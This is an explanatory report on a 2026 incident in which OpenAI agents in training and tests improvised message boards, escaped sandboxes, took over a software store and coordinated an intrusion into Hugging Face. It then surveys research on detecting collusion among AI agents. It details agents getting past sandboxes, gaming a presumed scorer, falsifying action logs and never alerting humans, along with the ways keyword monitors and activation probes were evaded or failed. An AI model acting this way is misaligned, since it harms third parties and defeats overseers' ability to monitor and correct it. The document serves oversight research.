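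The messages were harder to recognise automatically. Murtuza searched 13,692 edits for ordinary words about communication, such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found only 33 matching edits. A second search used the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", and found 4,320, or 31.6%. The second list came from reading the messages, so it would not have existed at the start. A monitor with a fixed list of suspicious words like the first would have missed almost all the messages.

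Looking for agents that edited the same page within 24 hours would not have worked well either. Murtuza's first test of this kind seemed to show significant coordination, but only because it accidentally left out every pair of edits by the same agent. With those pairs included, different agents edited the same page close together slightly less often than chance would predict. Many agents made several edits in a row, which hid the exchanges between agents in the overall figure.

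OpenAI was best placed to notice. Willison infers that the agents' web traffic passed through an intermediary server, or proxy, owned by the company. If so, the proxy's logs could have shown agents from one test repeatedly visiting an obscure wiki unrelated to their questions, perhaps as early as May. It isn't known whether anyone checked those logs before 21 June.

Von Arx and her colleagues found the site in late August, while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of site an agent with read-only access might still be able to write on. The type of wiki software that DSEwiki uses was near the top of its list. The search worked partly because one model's guesses helped predict where another had gone. The team recognised the posters as agents by their speed, their narrow focus on technical questions and the way they referred to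 themselves.

### The search for other sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search other websites for the odd names and phrases used on the wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). A volunteer group he belongs to soon claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, most with only a handful of posts.

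In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman report that Reuters compared the findings of six individuals or groups. Everyone the reporters spoke to counted more than ten newly found sites. One counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Most agreed on a core set of public wikis, sites for storing text, and link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Reuters could not verify each claim.

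Some of these traces are fairly specific. Nolan reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) that a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July. On text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. An unusual question that appears on two sites at about the same time is better evidence of a link than a shared username.

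By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Several investigators support the core set, but they searched for many of the same names, phrases and questions, so their findings are not fully independent. Their searches were also more likely to find agents that resemble those on DSEwiki. Agents that worked on other tasks and copied different early messages could have used sites that none of these searches would find.

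## The message board behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026

While some OpenAI agents filled the German wiki with answers, others left notes for one another inside the company's own systems. In July 2026, about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, using such notes to coordinate.

The two main accounts, both from 26 August, are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them read the agents' actions and written reasoning, access that outside researchers never had for the wiki.

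### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI ran these agents in *sandboxes*, closed environments intended to keep them apart and, in most cases, offline. The agents could still install software from a shared store, which ran on a program called Artifactory. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the store and failed, but accidentally left a file there. OpenAI's list of key events dates the earliest file of this kind to 20 April, so this one was probably not the first.

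On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a missing protein database. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking in.

OpenAI later found other cases in training where agents wrote notes in shared systems as a memory aid or a test. Agents that found the notes sometimes concluded that other agents were present and that they could work together. This is stigmergy, as with the termites' mud.

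By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June, they gained administrator rights over the store, and over the next week they shared commands and credentials. Their traffic crashed the store late on 4 July. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July, erasing the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day.

### Five days on the new board

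The main test was ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and let some run for days.

On 8 July, agents found a new way to communicate. Their permission to install software also let them create folders in the store, and they could write a message in a folder's name. One small board was active by 17:00 UTC. At about 23:00, an agent that did not know about this board started what became the main one. The agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

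Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Part of this growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, rather than from agents drawing each other in. Only a small minority of the agents in the tests ever used the board.

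Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and another later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the transcripts of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, but much of what the agents did over the next few days was an attempt to get past it.

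The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that passed with a calculated flag could not tell the others.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, as agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it to the board. At about 16:00, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By then, most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

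At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Impossible tasks and earlier training

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

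Impossible tasks look like a common cause of the agents' use of the board. Agents given one kept looking for another way to finish, and the software store was one of the few things they could reach. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. The two effects may overlap, since an agent that can't finish has more time to find the board.

About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official tool. It found that, in rare cases, some models had learned during training to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had then rewarded this. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised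 communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Part of that training took place while the earlier board existed. Erasing the messages on 6 July therefore didn't remove what the model had learned, and a new board appeared two days later. OpenAI thinks the training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious. The training can't be the whole explanation, because PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours experimenting with folders before it asked anyone for help.

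None of this shows how much the board itself added. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same tasks with private stores, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did in their small experiment. Outside researchers can't do this with the main model because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

### Why nine in ten joined the attack

Before 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working towards the attack, counting those that only looked for credentials. After an agent confirmed that it could read private data, the share rose to over 90%. That figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and some of them took part only briefly.

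A threshold model could explain this. Participation had settled at 20%, the discovery made joining more worthwhile, and each new participant then made it easier for others to join. But the same rise would have occurred if every agent had responded only to the discovery, and not to how many others had joined.

Participation climbed quickly from about 06:00, joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack at around noon. This timing doesn't settle whether agents were waiting for others to join or had read the news at different times.

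Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents tag the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the peak hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
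| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully. No tag recorded whether an agent joined because others had, so readers can't infer a threshold from the table. One agent knew that the attack was out of bounds but continued, citing both a common cause ("task impossible") and the influence of other agents ("peers doing it").

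The 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer could have formed that aim independently, since they faced the same test. But agents had been discussing the scorer on the board for more than two days, so the 97 may have picked up the aim from each other.

The two reports also describe the main motive differently. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, but the analysis agents judged that the main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. A monitor that looked only for stolen answers might therefore miss agents trying to learn how OpenAI graded them.

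Unlike the wiki's edits, the transcripts show what agents read, so someone with access to them could estimate an adoption curve. Wijk and colleagues did not publish one. Even with a curve, the effect of the number of participants would be hard to separate from the effect of the discovery, because participation rose on the same morning that news of the discovery spread. A laboratory experiment could vary only the number of participants.

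The surge would also have been a late warning, because one agent had extracted private data before most of the others joined. The first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers about 11 hours later.

### Whether anyone led

Nobody planned the message board, which an agent called PHASEONE10841 started to get help with its own task. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise that it had inspired the other agents. It reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

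About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget for its run introduced itself. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. The new agent became the most prominent coordinator of the next two days. It sent hundreds of assignments, which the investigators estimate were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July.

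The successor influenced more agents than those figures suggest, because agents that accepted work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

The successor did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 had prompted the search for credentials, and other agents coordinated the attack once it was under way. One of them had been the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. That agent had been on the board only a short time in human terms, but it had something others wanted to use.

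So the joint action began without a leader and later had several, much as organisations became more prominent later in some human protests. An overseer who had removed the successor on 9 July would have disrupted a lot of work, but might not have prevented the attack. By early on 12 July, all 11 agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary participants had stopped too, so we can't tell how much the loss of the coordinators mattered. On 13 July another agent was coordinating work on the board.

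Explicit coordination was a small part of what agents wrote. About 37,000 messages shared information or ideas and 19,000 asked for something, while about 3,800 were labelled as plans, holds, assignments or similar. These counts depend mostly on a message's opening word, so they leave out assignments that agents phrased as questions or replies.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Hundreds of agents working with the same systems got in each other's way, so they developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a job, post HOLD to ask others to wait, or post VETO to stop a proposal.

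The agents could make repairs that copying each other would not produce. In one case, a team had prepared a replacement file that only one agent, its owner, was supposed to edit. The file disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how the team had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown during which others could veto the plan, and restored the file when no one did. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned.

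The rules often worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another complained in its reasoning that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD.

Agents also invented personal mailboxes, folders where others could leave them messages. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found came about eight hours after that. The mailboxes therefore arose first from a common cause and later from imitation.

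Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check whether messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

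### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. For example, an agent could try to learn about the scorer by leaving behind a script that would report to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. A malfunction in the script could make the agent fail, and only other agents would benefit from the report.

The successor assigned agents to recruit volunteers for such tests, especially among those with little time left. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, a recruiter urged it to keep its commitment because the result could "save hundreds". The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Another agent tried to force its own system to reset and never reported back. The other agents concluded that the damage was permanent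 and told everyone not to repeat the test.

Given Olson's free-rider problem, we would expect agents to wait for others to take such risks. Wijk and colleagues did not notice such free-riding, and found that agents often cited helping their peers as a reason for volunteering. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because their transcripts contained a calculated flag. One such agent, which still had a very large budget, decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". These agents thought they had little to lose, so their volunteering is weaker evidence of altruism than it first appears.

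Agents with more to lose could be more careful. The agent that invented the reporting scripts decided its own script was too risky and deleted it minutes before submitting its answer.

### One refusal and no reports

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. The investigators describe only one agent refusing to take part, after it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

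The agents occasionally held back because of the group's own rules. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed this as *social engineering*, meaning tricking or pressuring people into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed the email had also found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first successful attack.

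The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to report. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the responsible authority.

A clear way to report problems might have changed this, but the incident doesn't show whether it would have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the issues behind the incident. An agent is more likely to look for an unacceptable way out when its task is impossible and it has no approved way to give up.

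### The missed warnings

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem well before the attack. The table gives the time from each sign to 11 July, when agents first extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What people saw | Who saw it | What happened next | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The activity continued, and OpenAI has given no specific reason | 46 days |
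| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test | 14 days |
| 4–6 July | A crashed store, then an unauthorised account and altered settings | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the known flaw and restarted tests on 7 July | About 6 days |
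| 19 July | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later | None; 8 days late |

The response to the 27 June warning is the hardest to excuse, because responders had already found both the message board and the agents' attempts to move through the network. More sensitive detection would not have helped much if the people on call still thought the test could continue.

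In early July, OpenAI took the problem seriously but treated it mainly as a software flaw. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. Responders closed the route agents had used to become administrators, but agents could still write to a place that other agents could read, so they could start the new board without administrator rights.

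Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after investigating the previous day's alert.

By 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the board's store, and had used them to regain administrator access. They built on the earlier agents' work without ever having run at the same time as them.

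OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. We know about these signs only through an investigation of the attack that followed, so this isn't a fair test of how useful each one was. OpenAI has not published how often similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so we can't calculate their precision.

### How investigators reconstructed the events

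Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI added transcripts it had found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board, bringing the total to about 1,300.

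They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the likely author of 99, which suggests very few participants were missing. Their earlier drafts, based on the smaller sets, had missed major parts of the story, including the successful tampering with transcripts.

The transcripts were often millions of words long, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The analysis used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages but made serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled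 them.

The records may also be unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but overseers would benefit from comparing transcripts with a record that agents can't access.

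OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from noted exceptions, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by what they wrote.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it found later

Before the attack, OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that its own staff used for coding. It has since extended the monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every model connected to tools. The monitors check for behavior such as deception, cheating and attempts to get around security, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding.

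The rule for responding to alerts is probably more important, given the decision of 27 June. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and it plans to include unauthorised coordination between agents in its list of reasons to escalate.

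OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it covers only one known case. It doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise across millions of ordinary runs, or whether staff tired of false alarms would still pause tests when an alert came in.

The search for other incidents has continued. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the attack as the most severe case of its kind the company had found. But the company now attributed it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks, whereas it had earlier seen it mainly as a security issue.

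By then, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some of it was "agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents posting information on other people's sites. On 25 September, the company added that some agents had sent training and test data through outside services. One agent can do any of this alone, so these cases need not involve coordination.

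AI companies besides OpenAI had also disclosed worrying events by the end of September, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents. In late September, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity and expected the review to take considerable time.

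## Detectors of group behaviour tested on AI agents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an alert. This requires recognising the coordination first, which is difficult for a monitor that examines one agent at a time. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes work by Makins and colleagues, who split an attack across several instances of a model. The attack got past such monitors unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

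Researchers have therefore looked for signs of coordination in whole groups. Their detectors use evidence ranging from the agents' actions to the numbers inside the models.

### Whether a group predicts its own future

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination among agents that could not communicate. Ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see each other's guesses or know how many agents were playing.

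Agents that all act alike usually lose this game. If the target is 73 and all ten agents guess 7, the total of 70 is too low. If they all then guess 8, the total of 80 is too high, and the group may go back and forth indefinitely. The group would succeed if seven agents guessed 7 and three guessed 8, but they have no way to arrange this.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona version also gave each agent a name, a job and a personality. The third version kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might guess and to complement the group.

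Riedl then tested whether the group as a whole predicted its own future better than its members did separately. The main calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 73 and ten agents, an equal share is 7.3, so a guess of 8 becomes +0.7.
2. Add up these differences to get the group's error, which is +7 if everyone guesses 8.
3. Measure how much the group's error in one round reveals about its error in the next.
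4. Subtract how much each agent's guess, taken alone, reveals about the group's next error.

As a formula, this is

*S* = *I*(*V*(t); *V*(t + 1)) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ(t); *V*(t + 1))

Here *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is the adjusted guess of agent *k*, and the sum runs over all the agents. *I* is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl classed every value as high or low, so each can provide at most one bit, the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

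Suppose two agents' choices each look like coin tosses, but rounds in which they match always alternate with rounds in which they differ. Knowing whether they matched in one round is enough to predict whether they will match in the next, which gives one bit of information. Knowing only one agent's choice gives none. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the pair has a pattern that neither agent shows alone.

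Now suppose both agents always make the same choice and switch together every round. Their shared choice predicts the next one perfectly, but so does either agent's choice alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Riedl acknowledges that the score is lower when agents duplicate each other's information. The test could therefore miss groups whose members mostly copy one another, as many agents on the German wiki did.

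### Separating influence from a common cause

Riedl's agents all received the same feedback, so they could behave similarly without responding to one another. To rule this out, a researcher needs a comparison that keeps the shared feedback and removes only the agents' influence on one another.

Suppose two agents work on a task in which half the rounds are hard. Each looks at a shared page in 80% of the hard rounds and 10% of the easy ones, which makes 45% overall. If they ignore each other, both will look in 64% of the hard rounds and 1% of the easy ones, or 32.5% of all rounds. An overseer who estimated the chance rate by shuffling each agent's rounds separately would get only 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. The agents would seem to be coordinating, although each was only reacting to how hard the round was.

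The overseer can avoid this mistake by pairing each agent with one from a separate run of the same task. Those two agents cannot have influenced each other during the task, but they meet the hard rounds at the same time, so they should both look in 32.5% of rounds on average. If the original pair both looked in 40% of rounds, the extra 7.5 percentage points would be evidence of influence. An overseer who knows which rounds are hard can get the same result by shuffling the hard rounds and the easy rounds separately.

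Separate runs do not remove earlier influence. If messages from past agents affected a model's training, as may have happened before the Hugging Face attack, agents in both runs will have learned from them.

In Riedl's game, the feedback depends on the group's own guesses, so agents from different groups would have received different feedback. Riedl instead shuffled the data in two ways. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which destroyed any lasting roles. The other rearranged short blocks of rounds, which disrupted coordination that developed over time. Riedl also simulated agents that each searched for the number mechanically and ignored the rest of the group.

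On the main test, about 3.5% of the groups had results significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The combined results of all 600 groups were nevertheless highly significant. Riedl's evidence therefore concerns groups of this kind in general, and an overseer could not use the test to decide whether a particular group was coordinating.

Another test measured how much information about a pair of agents' next guesses was in their two current guesses together but in neither alone. It was significant in about 32% of groups, but the results depended heavily on the choice of comparison. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed significant coordination, while the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl corrected for what the mechanical agents would have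 done, only the groups told to think about others showed significant coordination.

The clearest difference between the instructions appeared in sets of three agents. Their current guesses predicted the group's next error only when Riedl had told the agents to think about others. Those instructions also told agents to complement the group, so this is weak evidence about coordination that nobody suggests to them. The three kinds of group solved the puzzle about equally often.

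*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use calculations like Riedl's before claiming that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. Because Riedl's results depended so much on the baseline, researchers should probably report results against several baselines.

### Accounts that behave too much alike

Social media companies have a similar problem with *information operations*, organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Many have used simple tactics, such as posting at the same time, flooding a hashtag or re-sharing each other's messages. Investigators can draw a network that links accounts with unusually similar behaviour, then look for dense clusters.

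One measure, *cosine similarity*, compares the posts that two accounts have re-shared. If each account has re-shared four posts and they have two in common, their similarity is 2 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often give less weight to posts that many accounts re-share, because two accounts that both re-share an obscure post are more likely to be connected than two that both re-share a popular one.

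In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) used measures like this in a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom agreed with the campaign.

The researchers varied how much the campaign agents knew. In the simplest version, the agents knew their goal but not who shared it. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they met privately every five steps to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a ranked list of five.

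When the campaign agents were more organised, they formed a denser network, wrote more similar messages and re-shared posts closer together in time. Their hashtag also spread sooner. But telling agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as letting them deliberate and vote. Agents may therefore need very little organisation to act together once they can recognise one another. On the German wiki, the many names containing "OpenAI" could have helped agents recognise one another.

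The simplest version is a useful baseline because ten agents with the same goal and hashtag will resemble one another even if they never interact. A platform would rarely have such a baseline, and it would also have to find the campaign accounts, whereas Orlando and colleagues already knew which ten agents to compare.

Similar behaviour can be a misleading sign of coordination. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same model to write their posts, which could make their accounts look connected. Coordinating agents may also look unrelated if they divide up a job, as the pair in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment did.

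### Probes inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to detect from these numbers whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Outsiders usually cannot use these methods because they require access to the model's internals.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested collusion detection on committees of four agents voting between two options. In half the runs, the researchers told two members to steer the vote towards the worse option and gave them a private channel to plan in. A probe then gave each agent a suspicion score, and the researchers combined the four scores in several ways. *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score, while *Deception Split* subtracts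 the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.

Researchers often rate such detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All four models that Rose and colleagues tested reached 1.00 on the committees. The best method for each model also reached 0.99 or 1.00 on games of blackjack in which one agent signalled the card count to another through ordinary table talk. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversations instead, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of collusion from the committees.

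A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable as an alarm if collusion is rare. The researchers also tested the probes on six new kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama 3.1 70B caught 38% of colluding runs.

The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In a setting designed by Shi and colleagues, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending each other enough of the work to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded, for example by accepting work it could not verify. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance on these rounds, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged poorly without meaning to collude.

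### What the probes respond to

Mohsin and Rahman noticed that a probe could succeed in these tests by recognising an instruction to collude, whether or not the agent decided to follow it. Every colluding agent had received such an instruction, and no honest agent had.

They built a new set of committees from copies of Qwen3-14B and added honest groups that might look suspicious. Some agents were told to collude but refused. Others used a private channel for an honest purpose. In other groups, agents openly preferred the option that colluders would have promoted, or the chair publicly favoured it because of its cost.

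When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe the same way Rose and colleagues did, it ranked colluders above refusers 46% of the time, no better than guessing. They also rebuilt a detector called AcMAS, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged refusers almost as often as colluders.

| Agents | Share that the AcMAS-style detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
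| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Agents that coordinated honestly in private | 76% |
| Ordinary honest agents | 19% |

They then trained a stronger probe on examples that included refusers and other honest groups. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote, with false alarms on 1% of honest groups, and separated colluders from refusers perfectly. But when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages and remeasured the activations for the same public replies, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In a code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups in which agents had the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted accordingly.

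The results also depended on timing. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote without using a model, but it found nothing before the vote. Monitors that read the discussion also had little evidence to use, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the option before voting. The best reader of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate.

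To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices could still tell colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. This suggests that the decision leaves some trace in the activations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts to collude. Its worst errors were false alarms on honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

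Probes may be more useful for finding goals that a model has learned in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained a copy of the model on colluders' replies until it pushed the wrong option without any instruction. Their stronger probe distinguished these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. With the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it flagged every committee with such agents, but also 21% to 28% of honest committees. The researchers could not rule out that the probe was detecting some other trace of the training replies.

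Agents that know about a probe may also be harder to catch. When the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their activations, the probe caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. When they also told colluders to evade the monitor, the probe caught 55%, though resetting the probe's threshold recovered much of the loss.

The stronger probe scored 0.50 on episodes that Shi and colleagues had published, in which agents began colluding by themselves. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' version of the experiment, agents stated such reasoning in only two of the 229 colluding rounds. An overseer cannot know in advance which kind of group to expect, so it makes sense to monitor both text and activations.

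### Prices above the competitive level

Regulators usually cannot inspect a company's pricing agent, but they can see the prices it sets. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which simple learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level, and work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model agents did the same without being told to collude.

Suppose two shops each buy a product for €10, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge €16, each earns €300 a week. A shop that cuts its price to €15 earns €500 that week. If its rival retaliates and both charge €11 the next week, each earns €50. The shop that cut its price has then earned €550 over two weeks, when it would have earned €600 by staying at €16. An agent that has learned to expect retaliation can therefore keep its price high without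 sending any messages, and a monitor that only reads messages will not detect the coordination.

Screening a market means looking for patterns in prices, costs and sales that competition would not explain. A price of €16 is not enough by itself to show coordination. Costs may have risen for both shops, or both may use a model that tends to choose that price, which would be a common cause.

The response to a price cut is more informative. If the other shop stays at €16 and loses its customers, the matching prices probably came from a shared habit. If it matches the cut and both prices later return to €16, the agents are reacting to each other. The return to €16 matters more than the matched cut, because ordinary competitors also match price cuts.

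Screening can thus show that sellers respond to one another and that customers pay more as a result, but not that the sellers agreed to do so. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes competition law harder to enforce.

### Collusion in words and in actions

Nakamura and colleagues compared what agents said with what they did. They gave groups of agents cooperative jobs, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software tasks or transferring patients between hospitals. The researchers knew how many points every combination of choices would earn, so they could calculate each agent's *regret*, the number of extra points it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. If two suspected colluders have an average regret of 1 and the other agents have an average of 4, the pair has an advantage of 3.

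The researchers then gave two agents a private channel and measured what changed. They gave the pair no instruction to collude in one version and told them to maximise their combined reward in the other. A language model also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Version | Models whose pair gained an advantage through its actions | Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point |
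|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
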